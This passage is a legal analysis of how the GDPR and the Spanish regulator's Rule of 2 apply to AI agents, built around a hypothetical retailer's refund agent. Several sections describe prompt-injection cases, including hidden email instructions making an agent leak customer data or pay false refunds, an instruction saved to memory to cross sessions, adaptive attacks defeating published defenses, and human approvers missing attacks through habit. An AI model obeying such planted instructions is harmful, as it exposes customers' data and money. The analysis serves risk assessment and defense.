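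The people and organizations the ICO consulted disagreed about how much context agents should have. Many emphasized detailed controls that let an organization or user choose in advance what an agent may reach for a specific purpose. Some thought people might start with narrow access and widen it once the system was shown to work correctly. Others accepted that controls matter but preferred to give the agent a wider variety of information from the start, because context helps it learn, perform better and personalize its results. Some also warned that an agent without enough data and tools could do much less.

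Opening access gradually fits Article 25(2) well, since the default stays narrow and someone has to decide to widen it. But an agent's good record shows only that it handles data reliably. The retailer would have to establish separately that the agent needs more data.

The argument for wide context has some legal force, because the court compares alternatives that work just as effectively. If an agent makes more wrong refunds with less data, narrower access is not equally effective. Better personalization is a weaker reason, because the court held in *Mousse* that personalization is not necessary to a service if the company can offer an equivalent service without it. A deployer that wants wide access would need to show which tasks fail without it, not just that the agent performs better with context.

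Those consulted also told the ICO that they expect these problems to grow as the technology develops. The ICO says open-ended agents and rising demand for personalization may make it harder to comply with data minimization. It does not settle which technical measures will eventually allow agents to get good results while processing data appropriately. For now, it recommends choosing tools and databases carefully, masking personal information, and having the agent ask a person before it opens personal data. It also notes that agents rapidly infer new personal information, which organizations must manage under the same principle. If a company limits what its agent can read but lets it save every inference, the agent will still gain access to more personal information over time.

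Spain's regulator, the AEPD, reaches a similar position by looking at how the task is designed. In its guest-list example, an agent can download a whole list to check one name or ask the organizer about that one person. The AEPD also mentions a "zero-knowledge" method, which confirms a fact without exposing the data behind it. All these methods answer the same question, so under the court's test the download is hard to justify unless the others are impractical. The retailer can compare methods in the same way for its own database. An agent that asks "has order 5512 arrived?" needs a yes or no, and the retailer can give that answer without sharing the customer's record.

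The AEPD wants each controller to define which services and data stores an agent may reach for each processing activity, following the "need to know" principle, and to make sure the restrictions work. It warns against agents that try to be effective by "brute force", through the sheer volume of data they use. Without an access policy, an agent may base its actions on data it should not use, including outdated data, or pass data to third parties. The regulator also advises companies to catalogue their data first, because they cannot limit access to data they do not know they have. Emails, minutes and recordings are the hardest to catalogue, and they are also among the sources companies most want agents to search.

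Webber, a lawyer who writes for privacy professionals, also thinks that before companies deploy an agent, they should assess every field it can access. Webber asks whether a procurement agent needs a supplier's entire litigation files or only a risk score. The score would usually be enough to compare suppliers. But someone still has to read the files to produce it, so giving the agent a summary instead of the data may not reduce how much the company processes, even though it reduces what the agent can reach.

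### The retailer's six million fields

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 500 refund requests a day and needs six of the customer's 30 fields for each, such as the order number, delivery status and price. So it needs 3,000 fields a day but can reach all 6,000,000, which is 2,000 times as many.

If the retailer judges necessity separately for each task, a request justifies access to six fields, and the agent has no need to reach the other 5,999,994 while it works on that request. If the retailer judges necessity for the purpose as a whole, it can argue that the agent must be able to reach every customer's data, because any customer might ask for a refund. At 500 requests a day, each from a different customer, the agent would have dealt with all 200,000 customers after 400 days.

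Even so, the retailer has shown a need for only six fields per customer, or 1,200,000 in total. The remaining 4,800,000 fields are not used for refunds under either approach. The retailer could also exclude customers who can no longer claim a refund. The table assumes that 40,000 customers have an order recent enough to qualify.

| What the agent can reach | Fields | Multiple of a day's need |
|---|---:|---:|
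| The whole database | 6,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Six fields for every customer | 1,200,000 | 400 |
| Six fields for customers who can still claim a refund | 240,000 | 80 |
| Six fields for each customer who asks, only while the request is open | 3,000 over the day | 1 |

The wording of the GDPR favors judging the purpose as a whole. Article 5(1)(c) refers to the "purposes" of processing and Article 25(2) to "each specific purpose", and neither mentions tasks. But the AEPD applies minimization to both the processing activity and each operation within it. For example, an agent answering email can check the grammar without knowing the recipient's name and send the message without analyzing its content. *Mousse* also supports this approach. Although selling rail tickets was a single business, the court separated the passengers whose gender mattered from the rest.

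The choice between the two approaches matters less than it appears from the figures, because the necessity test requires comparing alternatives under both. If the agent can settle a customer's claim just as well when the retailer releases only her six fields after she gives her order number, permanent access to every customer's fields is not necessary, even for the purpose as a whole. The broader approach makes a difference only where granting access request by request is impractical or produces worse results. A fraud check that compares many customers' claims might be such a case, and the retailer would have to justify that check separately.

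Unusual requests do not greatly increase the data an agent needs. Suppose six fields are enough for 470 of the day's 500 requests, and the other 30 require information from the rest of the customer's record. The retailer could open all 24 remaining fields for those 30 customers, which adds 720 fields to the day's total, or pass the requests to an employee. Under the reasoning in *Mousse*, those 30 requests would not justify opening the same fields for all 200,000 customers.

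No provision sets a maximum ratio, and an authority would not fine the retailer for the number 2,000 alone. Every field also counts equally toward that number, although a note about an illness is more sensitive than a postcode. The number leaves out the shared mailbox, where customers write whatever they like and nobody can count the fields in advance. For the database, at least, the retailer can collect evidence by running the agent on past requests with six fields and then with 30, and comparing how many it settles correctly. If the results are the same, the retailer will struggle to justify letting the agent keep the other 24.

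## Which rules govern what an agent does

Suppose the retailer lets its agent access only the six fields it needs for a refund. The agent can still recommend a refund to an employee, pay it or refuse it, and data minimization treats all three alike because they use the same data. The principle does limit what the agent sends to the payment company, which needs a card reference and an amount but not the customer's complaint. It has little bearing on deletion, since deleting a record leaves the retailer with less data. The only possible objection under the principle is that the remaining data are no longer adequate for the purpose.

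Whether the agent should pay, refuse or delete is a matter for other parts of the GDPR.

### Sending data to someone else

Sending personal data to someone is a disclosure, so the retailer needs a legal basis for it. Article 13 also requires the retailer to tell customers who will receive their data, or at least which categories of recipient. The contract of sale covers replying to a customer about her own order and giving her address to the carrier. It would not cover sending her order history to a market research firm.

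Agents also disclose data partway through a task. If the retailer's agent types a customer's name into a search engine, the search company receives it, even if the agent never mentions the search in its final reply. The AEPD describes such calls to outside services as partial outputs, which the agent's user may not notice.

The retailer's duties then depend on the recipient's role. In the AEPD's analysis, a service that supplies opening hours and cannot link the request to anyone has no role under data protection law. A company that translates customers' letters for the retailer is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract with it. When a clinic's agent sends an insurer the cost of a patient's treatment, the insurer is a separate controller and needs its own legal basis.

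The duty to inform people also limits which services an agent may call. The AEPD expects controllers to identify any additional recipients an agent brings in, and a company cannot do this if the agent picks services as it works. The regulator recommends a catalogue of approved services for security and reliability, and the retailer could use the same catalogue to work out whom to name in its privacy notice.

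### Decisions without a person

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first opportunity to do so.

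SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and gives the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

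The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was poor, so the score significantly affected the applicant. If it counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would escape the rule, and the bank generally could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a controller can breach it even if nobody complains.

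*SCHUFA* therefore matters for agents that only advise. If a retailer buys fraud scores from an outside provider and its employees refuse nearly every refund with a poor score, the provider may be making the decision. The judgment applies less directly when the retailer's own agent produces the score, because the court was concerned about a gap in protection between separate companies. Even so, the retailer can hardly call a refusal a human decision if an employee approves whatever the agent proposes. The AEPD's criteria for effective supervision include authority to change the outcome, independence, relevant skills, and enough information and time for each case.

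Many of an agent's actions fall outside Article 22. The AEPD's example is an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries matched to interests they have declared. The article applies only to actions that have legal effects or could affect someone to a similar degree, for instance by changing the person's circumstances or choices, having a lasting impact or, in extreme cases, excluding the person. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

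Refunds are harder to classify. A customer could argue that a refusal decides a claim under her contract, which is a legal effect however small the sum. The retailer could reply that she can still take her claim to court, and that losing €20 is not comparable to being refused a loan. It could also point out that the preamble describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, whereas its agent only checks whether the carrier scanned a parcel, although the article contains no such condition. The retailer probably has the better argument when the lost parcel is cheap, but its case would be much weaker if the agent closed her account on suspicion of fraud, because that judges her reliability and may permanently stop her from buying there.

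If Article 22 applies, the agent may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorizes it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Where the retailer relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer ask for human intervention, express her view and contest the result. It must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

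The limits on special category data are difficult to apply to an agent that reads free text. A customer may explain that she missed a deadline because she was in the hospital. The agent must not base a decision of this kind on that remark unless she has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. In either case, the retailer also needs suitable safeguards.

The UK has adopted a more permissive approach to automated decisions, according to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*. The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the change.

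### Security that matches the risk

An agent that emails one customer's order to another has not made a decision about either of them, so Article 22 does not help. The AEPD treats the danger to confidentiality as a matter of risk management, which four provisions require:

- Article 5(1)(f) makes appropriate security one of the basic principles, alongside purpose limitation and data minimization.
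- Article 32 requires security measures that fit the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It covers accidental or unlawful destruction and alteration as well as disclosure.
- Article 24 requires measures that fit the risk for compliance with the regulation as a whole.
- Article 25(1) requires the controller to build data protection into its processing from the time it chooses the means, which is before the agent runs.

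Article 32 also binds processors, so a company that supplies an agent as a service has its own security duty. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports the ICO's early view that leaving governance to end users will not always work, and that suppliers may have to put robust controls in place before deployment.

The CJEU explained how to judge such measures in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) calls the first judgment specifically on the subject. In July 2019 the media revealed that attackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's computer system. Data on more than six million people ended up online. One of them, VB, sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly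 because she had not proved that the agency's security was at fault.

The CJEU instead required the agency, as the controller, to prove that its security measures were appropriate. A successful attack does not by itself show that they were inadequate, because the GDPR aims to reduce the risk of breaches, not to eliminate it. The national court must review the measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks of a breach that the processing creates, including their likelihood and severity. It then examines whether the measures fit those risks, looking at how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice.

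A controller is still liable for a breach caused by an outside attack if its own failure to comply with the GDPR made the breach possible. According to the CJEU's press release *Cybercrime* (2023), fear of misuse can itself count as damage, so a company may owe compensation for a leak before anyone has misused the data.

The retailer's agent can be reviewed the same way. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction that the agent obeys. At 500 emails a day, the agent would obey about 18 such instructions a year. If it can open only one customer's record per email, each attack exposes one customer. If it can search the whole database, the first attack could expose all 200,000.

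The second stage concerns what the retailer did about this. It might have instructed the agent never to reveal customer data, which is easy to do but relies on the model to ignore the attacker. It might also have used ordinary software to stop the agent from emailing any address except the one on the order. That would stop an attacker with no order of his own, but a dishonest customer could still try to have someone else's details sent to him. The retailer would need test results to prove that either measure works, and Article 32 lists regular testing among the measures a controller may need. The AEPD warns against piling up safeguards without evidence, which it calls "security theatre".

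The AEPD recommends human approval before irreversible actions, which would include permanent deletions, messages and payments. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* also singles out deletion and sending as needing particular attention. If an employee spent two minutes on each of the retailer's 500 daily refunds, approval would take nearly 17 hours a day. Article 32 allows the retailer to take the cost of that staff time into account, and the AEPD accepts that autonomy can vary with risk. Reviewing only the 30 unusual requests would take an hour. The retailer would then need automatic checks on the other 470, such as confirming that each refund goes to the card used to pay for the order.

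### When an impact assessment is necessary

Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly if it uses new technology. The AEPD has no doubt that agents are a new technology, but it does not think every agent needs an assessment. It looks at the processing and the type of agent, so a company may need an assessment to use an agent for one job but not for another. A company that already has an assessment for the processing should review it.

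The article expressly requires an assessment when a company evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The retailer would probably meet that description if its agent scored all 200,000 customers for fraud and closed accounts based on the scores. Tracing parcels is much less likely to require an assessment, although the agent's access to a mailbox containing customers' private remarks might change that. If an assessment shows a high risk that the retailer cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the retailer to consult the supervisory authority before processing the data.

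### Is the combination itself a legal matter?

None of these articles mentions an agent that both reads private data and acts. Suppose the retailer can justify each permission it has granted, because the agent must read the mailbox to receive complaints, read order data to check them and send email to answer them. The retailer could then argue that the combination cannot be a breach, since each permission is justified.

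That argument works only if the law assesses permissions one at a time. Article 32 refers to the risks of the processing, and in the Bulgarian case the CJEU told national courts to begin with those risks. The difference becomes clear if the retailer considers two designs:

- In the first design, one agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and writes the reply.
- In the second design, one agent reads the complaint and passes on only an order number, through a field that accepts nothing but digits. Another agent, which never sees the customer's text, looks up that order and writes to the address on it.

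The retailer grants the same permissions in both designs, but an attacker's hidden instruction cannot pass through a field that accepts only digits. The two designs would be equally acceptable if permissions were the only test, but they may not be under Article 25(1), which applies to the choice of means. The AEPD counts selecting and configuring an agent as part of that choice.

The retailer may still have good reasons to prefer the first design. The second agent cannot respond to a customer who explains that a neighbor took in her parcel, so an employee would have to handle such cases. The CJEU allows controllers some discretion over their measures, and a single agent with narrow database access and tight limits on recipients might be secure enough.

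The harder disagreement is over prompt injection, which no measure reliably prevents. A company could argue that the law does not require it to do what nobody can. A regulator could reply that the company can always remove one of the agent's permissions. Both could cite the CJEU judgment that accepted some risk will remain but also expected measures to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible". The regulator's argument is stronger where removing a permission would barely affect the agent's work, as with an agent that can email anyone but only needs to email customers. Where the permission is essential, the company would have to limit the damage a hijacked agent could do.

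Even when every permission is justified, the retailer must therefore assess the risk that the permissions create together and be able to prove that its safeguards fit that risk. Combining data access with external actions is not unlawful in itself. These conclusions are inferences from general duties, since neither *SCHUFA* nor the Bulgarian case concerned an agent. The AEPD's Rule of 2 is a simpler test for much the same danger.

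### The retailer's actions, rule by rule

The retailer needs a legal basis for everything its agent does with personal data. Beyond that, different rules govern different actions:

| Action | Main rule | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to a customer about her order | Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 | Check the recipient against the order |
| Gives her address to a carrier | Articles 6 and 13 | Rely on the contract and tell her about the recipient |
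| Pays a refund | Article 32 | Check the order and the card |
| Refuses a refund | Article 22, if the effect is legal or significant | Let her reach a person and contest the refusal |
| Closes her account for suspected fraud | Articles 22 and 35 | Have a person decide, or meet an exception, and assess the impact first |
| Deletes her record | Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 | Verify the request and require approval |
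| Orders 10,000 cardboard boxes | None in the GDPR | No duty under data protection law |

Deletion needs particular care because it can be legally required in one case and a breach in another. If a customer asks the retailer to erase her data, Article 17 may require it to comply. If someone forges her request, the retailer has to prevent the deletion, which might also leave her without the proof she needs for a refund. The AEPD recommends considering ways to reverse an agent's actions, for example when the agent can modify personal data. A short delay before permanent deletion would allow this.

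### Actions without personal data

The GDPR does not cover the order for boxes, however much money the agent wastes, because the order contains no information about a person. The AEPD leaves such uses out of its guidance, citing the example of a system in which several agents investigate anomalies in data on the S&P 500 stock index. If such a system could trade, it could lose large sums without processing any personal data. An agent that deletes a company's product designs or stops a production line could also cause great harm without coming under the GDPR.

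In practice, the GDPR covers more actions than these examples suggest, because most business records contain personal data. An order for boxes may name the supplier's sales manager, and a server that an agent wipes may hold customer files. Even then, the GDPR protects only the people whose data are involved and does not cover the company's other losses.

Even an action that uses personal data can cause harm that the GDPR was not written to prevent. Suppose a customer tricks a retailer's agent into refunding him €2,000 for a €20 parcel. The agent has processed his name and card details, but the retailer bears the loss, and Articles 24 and 32 concern risks to the rights and freedoms of natural persons. These articles give the retailer a reason to make sure that refunds reach the right customer, but they would hardly require it to cap the amount.

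## The Spanish regulator's rule against combining three capabilities

The GDPR's security duties require a company to assess the combined risk of its agent's permissions, but they include no simple test for this. The AEPD's February 2026 guidance offers one, called the Rule of 2. An agent should not do all three of the following unless a person supervises its actions: process uncontrolled information, access sensitive information and act automatically. It may combine any two, but each pair needs its own safeguard.

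### From browser code to AI agents

The rule began in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. *The Rule Of 2* allows Chromium's code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a programming mistake can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory. High privilege means the code can do roughly whatever the user can. If code with both properties opens a malicious image from the internet, the attacker may get control of the user's files and accounts.

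Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that combines all three. Programmers can fix the code by switching to a safer language, running it in an isolated process with few privileges, or accepting input only from a source they can verify cryptographically. They can also convert the input into a much simpler format before the privileged code handles it. Chrome's developers admit that some existing code still breaks the rule, including the networking code on Windows.

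Willison's lethal trifecta of June 2025 was a similar warning for agents. Two months later, Willison (2025) noted the resemblance in *Chromium Docs* and dated the browser rule to 2019, whereas the AEPD dates it to 2021. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it leaves out attacks that make an agent delete files or spend money.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) drew on both and filled that gap. Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of the rule's three properties within a session until researchers find a way to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The third property covers any change of state as well as external communication, so it includes deleting a file or making a payment. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An agent that needs all three properties may run only with supervision.

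The AEPD cites both Chromium and Meta. The four versions differ in what they count and in what they allow:

| Version | First factor | Second factor | Third factor | Are all three ever allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Untrustworthy input | Unsafe programming language | High privilege | Generally not in new code |
| Willison | Untrusted content | Private data | Communication that could leak the data | No, for users who combine tools themselves |
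| Meta | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive systems or private data | Changing state or communicating externally | Yes, with human approval or another reliable check |
| AEPD | Uncontrolled information | Sensitive information | Automatic action inside or outside the organization | Yes, if a person supervises the actions |

### The email agent and the three permitted pairs

The AEPD illustrates the rule with an agent that answers email automatically. The agent receives messages that may contain a technical attack or an attempt to deceive. It has unrestricted access to sensitive information on the user's systems and can then act on its own. The AEPD concludes that this configuration "should not be allowed".

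The regulator's examples of automatic action include sending a reply, changing the agent's own long-term memory, and copying sensitive information into another of the organization's data stores. An assistant that cannot send anything may therefore still have the third factor if it saves notes about what it reads.

The AEPD regards three configurations as manageable "in the best-case scenario":

- **Uncontrolled and sensitive information:** the controller must prevent any automatic action that has an effect inside or outside the organization and that no person supervises.
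- **Sensitive information and automatic action:** the controller must guarantee the integrity and security of the information involved, whether internal or external.
- **Uncontrolled information and automatic action:** the agent must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

Meta illustrates the same pairs with an invented assistant called Email-Bot. A spam message contains instructions for the bot to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta could stop this by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, or by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. It could also let the bot send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

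That last option is more lenient than the Spanish rule because a fixed list of recipients can replace a person. For the same pair, the AEPD mentions only human supervision. A company that uses software to check every recipient could therefore satisfy Meta's version but not the literal wording of the AEPD's.

The AEPD's third pair is hard to apply to email. A message signed by a customer is personal data, so on a literal reading no agent that answers the public's mail could qualify. A more practical rule would exempt the message and forbid access to any other personal data, but the AEPD does not draw that distinction.

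### Two ways to redesign the retailer's agent

The retailer's agent has all three capabilities, since it reads a mailbox anyone can write to, queries the customer database, and sends email and issues refunds without approval. Reducing its access from 30 fields per customer to six would not change this, because those six fields are still personal data.

The retailer could point out that the AEPD's example concerns access "without restriction". That argument is somewhat persuasive if the agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote in, because an attacker who hijacked the agent could then steal little. It is much weaker if the agent can open six fields for all 200,000 customers.

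In one redesign, the agent still reads the mailbox and the database, but it only drafts replies and proposes refunds. An employee sends the replies and makes the payments. The retailer must also stop the agent from searching the web, loading images and saving notes to memory, because it could do these things before an employee sees a draft. This design complies with the rule because the agent has only the first pair of capabilities. Approving every request is expensive because it takes nearly 17 hours of staff time a day.

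The other redesign keeps the automatic payments and removes the text written by outsiders. A customer logs in to a web form, selects her order and picks a reason from a menu. The agent receives only those choices, checks the delivery status, refunds the card she paid with and sends a standard confirmation. This resembles Chromium's method of converting dangerous input into a simpler format. Employees can handle the few requests that do not fit the form.

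To count as the second pair, this design also needs reliable data behind the form. If the agent reads a notes field containing remarks from old complaints, a stranger's text can still reach it. The retailer would also have to guard against stolen customer accounts. The design is safer largely because it removes free text, the kind of input that made a language model useful. Without free text, an ordinary program could do most of the work.

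### What the rule weighs in law

The Rule of 2 is not binding law. The AEPD calls its guidance an introductory study, and a supervisory authority enforces the GDPR but cannot add prohibitions to it.

The AEPD also places the rule under risk management, after a discussion of Article 24, rather than under data minimization. In the Spanish original, it calls the rule a "regla general de mínimos" (a general rule setting minimum requirements) with a focus on cybersecurity. The AEPD considers the rule a good starting point for analysis, then lists matters the rule leaves out. These include whether the agent's information is complete and up to date, whether its access respects data minimization, and whether its automated actions rely on special category data or affect children.

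An agent can therefore pass the Rule of 2 and still break the law. If the retailer's agent can open all six million fields but an employee approves every action, the agent satisfies the rule, but the retailer would struggle to justify the access under data minimization. Conversely, an agent that sees only the six fields it needs for one refund may satisfy data minimization but fail the Rule of 2, because it reads an email from a stranger and pays the refund without supervision.

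Some of the AEPD's wording sounds stricter than this. It introduces the rule as a minimum threshold "that must never be crossed", but it uses that phrase for the original browser rule, which it says took only cybersecurity into account. The AEPD's conclusion about the email agent is firm, but is still the regulator's opinion of what good risk management requires.

A controller that ignores the rule has to defend its own assessment. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the controller must prove its security is appropriate. The AEPD also expects a controller to justify and document how much autonomy it gives an agent, and to base that decision on evidence. If the retailer kept its original design, it would have to show how it assessed the danger of a hijacked agent, what limits the damage, and that those limits work. It should also be able to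 explain why neither approval nor a web form was practical. The AEPD's rule would make it hard for the retailer to claim after a leak that nobody had warned of the danger.

The evidence would have to come from demanding tests. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and the related practice of jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules). In their original tests, most of these defenses had reportedly stopped nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Entrants in a 500-person competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12. If the retailer tested its agent only against a fixed list of known attacks, the results would prove little.

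### How law firms describe it

Companies often learn of such guidance from law firms, whose summaries of the rule differ from one another and from the original. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) presents it as an absolute ban on combining the three factors and does not mention human supervision, so a reader could conclude that the retailer's first redesign was forbidden.

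Freshfields correctly describes the rule as a bar on combining all three capabilities without human oversight, but then says that no more than two may be present. It also suggests that companies may treat the AEPD's safeguards, including this rule, as a compliance checklist. That gives the rule too much weight, since the AEPD warns against "checkbox security" and presents the rule as a starting point for analysis.

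Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* errs in the other direction by describing the combination as unacceptable "without corresponding safeguards". A company might take those safeguards to include a filter for suspicious email, but the AEPD is more specific about what each pair of capabilities needs. Linklaters also discusses the rule under automated decision-making, so a reader might assume that it matters only when Article 22 applies, although the AEPD's own example is an agent that answers ordinary email.

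### Are two factors safe?

Chromium's rule gives a reason to doubt the agent version, which is more lenient. Chromium's programmers can avoid the unsafe component by using a safe language, but no language model yet reliably ignores planted instructions. By Chromium's logic, every agent already has the unsafe component, so it should have either trusted input or low privilege. Willison and Meta instead divide privilege into access to data and the power to act, and count them as separate factors, so an agent may read untrusted text and keep one of the two.

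Each pair leaves some danger:

- **An agent that reads hostile email and private data** cannot act alone, but it can mislead the person who does. A planted instruction might make it report that a parcel never arrived, or put another customer's address in a draft.
- **An agent that uses private data and acts automatically** can still make mistakes, such as confusing two customers with the same name. Its trusted sources may also turn hostile, for instance if an attacker takes over a friend's email account.
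- **An agent that reads hostile email and acts automatically** can do harm without seeing any private data. If it can pay refunds, a stranger may persuade it to pay him.

The AEPD's and Meta's versions of the rule treat that last agent differently. Meta counts access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and a payment system is surely sensitive, so the agent would have all three of Meta's properties. The AEPD counts only sensitive information, so the agent might have just two of its factors. The narrower definition suits a data protection authority, but Meta's is better for a company that wants to protect its own money.

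Attackers can also spread an attack over several sessions. Meta counts properties within a single session, which ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. Suppose the retailer's agent reads a hostile email on Monday, without access to customer data, and saves the attacker's instruction in a note. On Tuesday it reads no outside mail, but it consults the note while handling refunds. Each session has only two properties, yet the instruction has reached an agent that has private data and can act. The AEPD's second pair deals with this better, because the retailer must guarantee the integrity of internal information, which would include the note.

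The rule's defenders present it as a partial protection. Meta describes it as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection and acknowledges that it does not cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta calls it a supplement to least privilege. Willison considers it the best practical advice available as long as no defense against prompt injection is reliable. The rule's main advantage is that a company can apply it before deployment by checking a list of permissions, without estimating how often attacks will succeed.

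Others may object that the rule excludes the most useful agents. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit easily, such as background agents, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta suggests that an agent can sometimes change configuration partway through a task. For example, it could search the internet first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That would suit an agent preparing a report, but not the retailer's agent, which has to answer the customer at the end.

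### When approval counts as supervision

Much therefore depends on the person who supervises the agent. The AEPD does not define supervision as approval of every step, so monitoring the agent while it works might sometimes be enough, for example when the company can reverse the agent's changes. But the AEPD wants a person to approve the retailer's emails and refunds beforehand because they are irreversible. An employee who reads the agent's log every Friday would learn of a leak too late to stop it.

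Approval can also become a habit. The AEPD warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output. It thinks users' trust in an agent and their lack of information can make this bias worse. Meta likewise accepts that a design that follows its rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

Neither measures how often this happens, but it would probably happen at the retailer. If the agent obeys about 18 hidden instructions a year, an employee who checks every proposal will see a malicious one only about once every 20 days. Between attacks, nearly every proposal deserves approval, so the employee gets into the habit of approving them.

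The AEPD calls for regular audits of whether human supervision is effective. The retailer could run one by planting false proposals among the real ones. If employees catch 60 out of 100, about seven of the year's 18 attacks would get through, and the retailer would have evidence that approval alone was not an adequate safeguard.

The information employees see matters as much as how attentive they are. If the screen shows only a €20 refund to a named customer, they can't tell that the card belongs to someone else. The mismatch is obvious if the screen also shows the order, the original card and the proposed one. Employees may not see an instruction written in white text, but they can see that the agent is about to send a customer's details to an unfamiliar address.

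If people start approving actions out of habit, a company could ask them for fewer approvals. The AEPD suggests requiring approval only for actions that are irreversible, have a high impact or look unusual, and letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases over a certain amount. For processes that greatly affect people's rights, it suggests having two people check the result. Asking less often should keep people more alert, but it is hard to reconcile with the first permitted pair, which requires a person to supervise every automatic action that has an effect. The retailer could resolve this conflict by using the web form for routine refunds and keeping human approval for complaints written in free text.

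Companies could also automate some of the supervision. Meta is researching whether other agents could perform the checks its rule requires. The AEPD thinks supervision should be at least as automated as the processing it covers, and mentions using agents to monitor other agents. In Madrid in May 2026, its president, Lorenzo Cotino, called for more human control over AI but expected that supervision would have to be automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already has an "auto mode" in which software takes over most approvals, and in 2026 the company made it the default on several plans, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*.

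Automated supervisors are not subject to fatigue, but a second language model that reads the same hostile email may follow the same instruction. An ordinary program that checks the recipient against the order is not vulnerable to this, but it can catch only the problems its programmers anticipated. The retailer could use such a program to reject obvious errors and leave employees the cases that need judgment.

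The controller remains responsible no matter who approves an action. The AEPD warns companies against blaming the supervisor for failures that began with the system's design. If the retailer gives an employee 500 proposals to review a day and ten seconds for each, it cannot defend a leak by showing that the employee clicked "approve".

### Other authorities since February 2026

Freshfields called the Spanish guidance the current benchmark and a likely preview of what other regulators would expect. There is no clear sign that another data protection authority has adopted, adapted or rejected the Rule of 2 itself.

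France has come closest to publishing comparable work. On 20 July 2026, its data protection authority, the CNIL, and the country's AI and Digital Council released a note on agents, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (2026) describes as exploratory. According to DPA, a newsletter on digital regulation, the note explains how features such as persistent memory and access to external data may affect purpose limitation, data minimization, transparency and storage limitation. The note starts from GDPR principles, whereas the Rule of 2 starts from an agent's capabilities.

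Ireland's view may matter more in practice because its Data Protection Commission is the lead EU authority for several of the global technology companies it has been questioning about agents. Spain's guidance rests on articles that apply throughout the EU, so the Irish authority could reach the same conclusion about an agent with all three factors, but it is not required to use the Spanish test.

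## User consent, household use and people who never agreed

Unlike the retailer's agent, which uses customers' data on behalf of a company, a personal agent works for one person who has asked for it. Suppose Clara, the customer whose parcel never came, rents a personal agent from a technology company. She connects it to her mailbox, which holds 40,000 messages from 1,500 people, gives it her card number and lets it answer mail without asking her. The agent now has wide access to private data and can act on her behalf, and Clara might fairly ask why data protection law should interfere.

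### What Clara's consent covers

Under Article 4(11) of the GDPR, consent is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes. The controller must be able to prove consent and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Clara's click to let the agent into her mailbox doesn't necessarily meet this definition. The European Data Protection Board dealt with a similar ambiguity in Guidelines 06/2020, on companies that connect to people's bank accounts. EU payments law requires those companies to get the user's "explicit consent", but the Board treats this as contractual permission to access the account. The legal basis for processing the data is normally the contract.

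Clara's company could likewise rely on its contract for the tasks she orders and ask for her consent to optional extras. Either way, her agreement satisfies only Article 6. The principles in Article 5 bind the controller whatever its legal basis, and no provision of the regulation lets a person waive them.

The Board illustrates this with an invented company, HappyPayments, which gives people an overview of their spending. A user wants to see the last two months from two banks, so she ticks boxes for the amount, the date and the recipient's name. HappyPayments requests only those fields for those two months, not the recipients' account numbers or the text that came with each payment. Similarly, if Clara asks her agent to collect the bookings for a trip to Lisbon, it may need 25 messages from six senders, out of 40,000 in her mailbox. Her general permission to open the mailbox does not make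 the rest necessary for that task.

Clara can change this result by changing the purpose. If she wants the agent to answer all her incoming mail, it has to read all of it. The company might also argue that she wants an agent ready for any request, so it must copy her whole archive into an index. Searching the archive when she asks would intrude less, and if that works as well, the index is unnecessary. But searching by meaning instead of by keyword usually requires an index, so the company would have a reasonable argument for one if it could show that keyword searches miss what users ask for.

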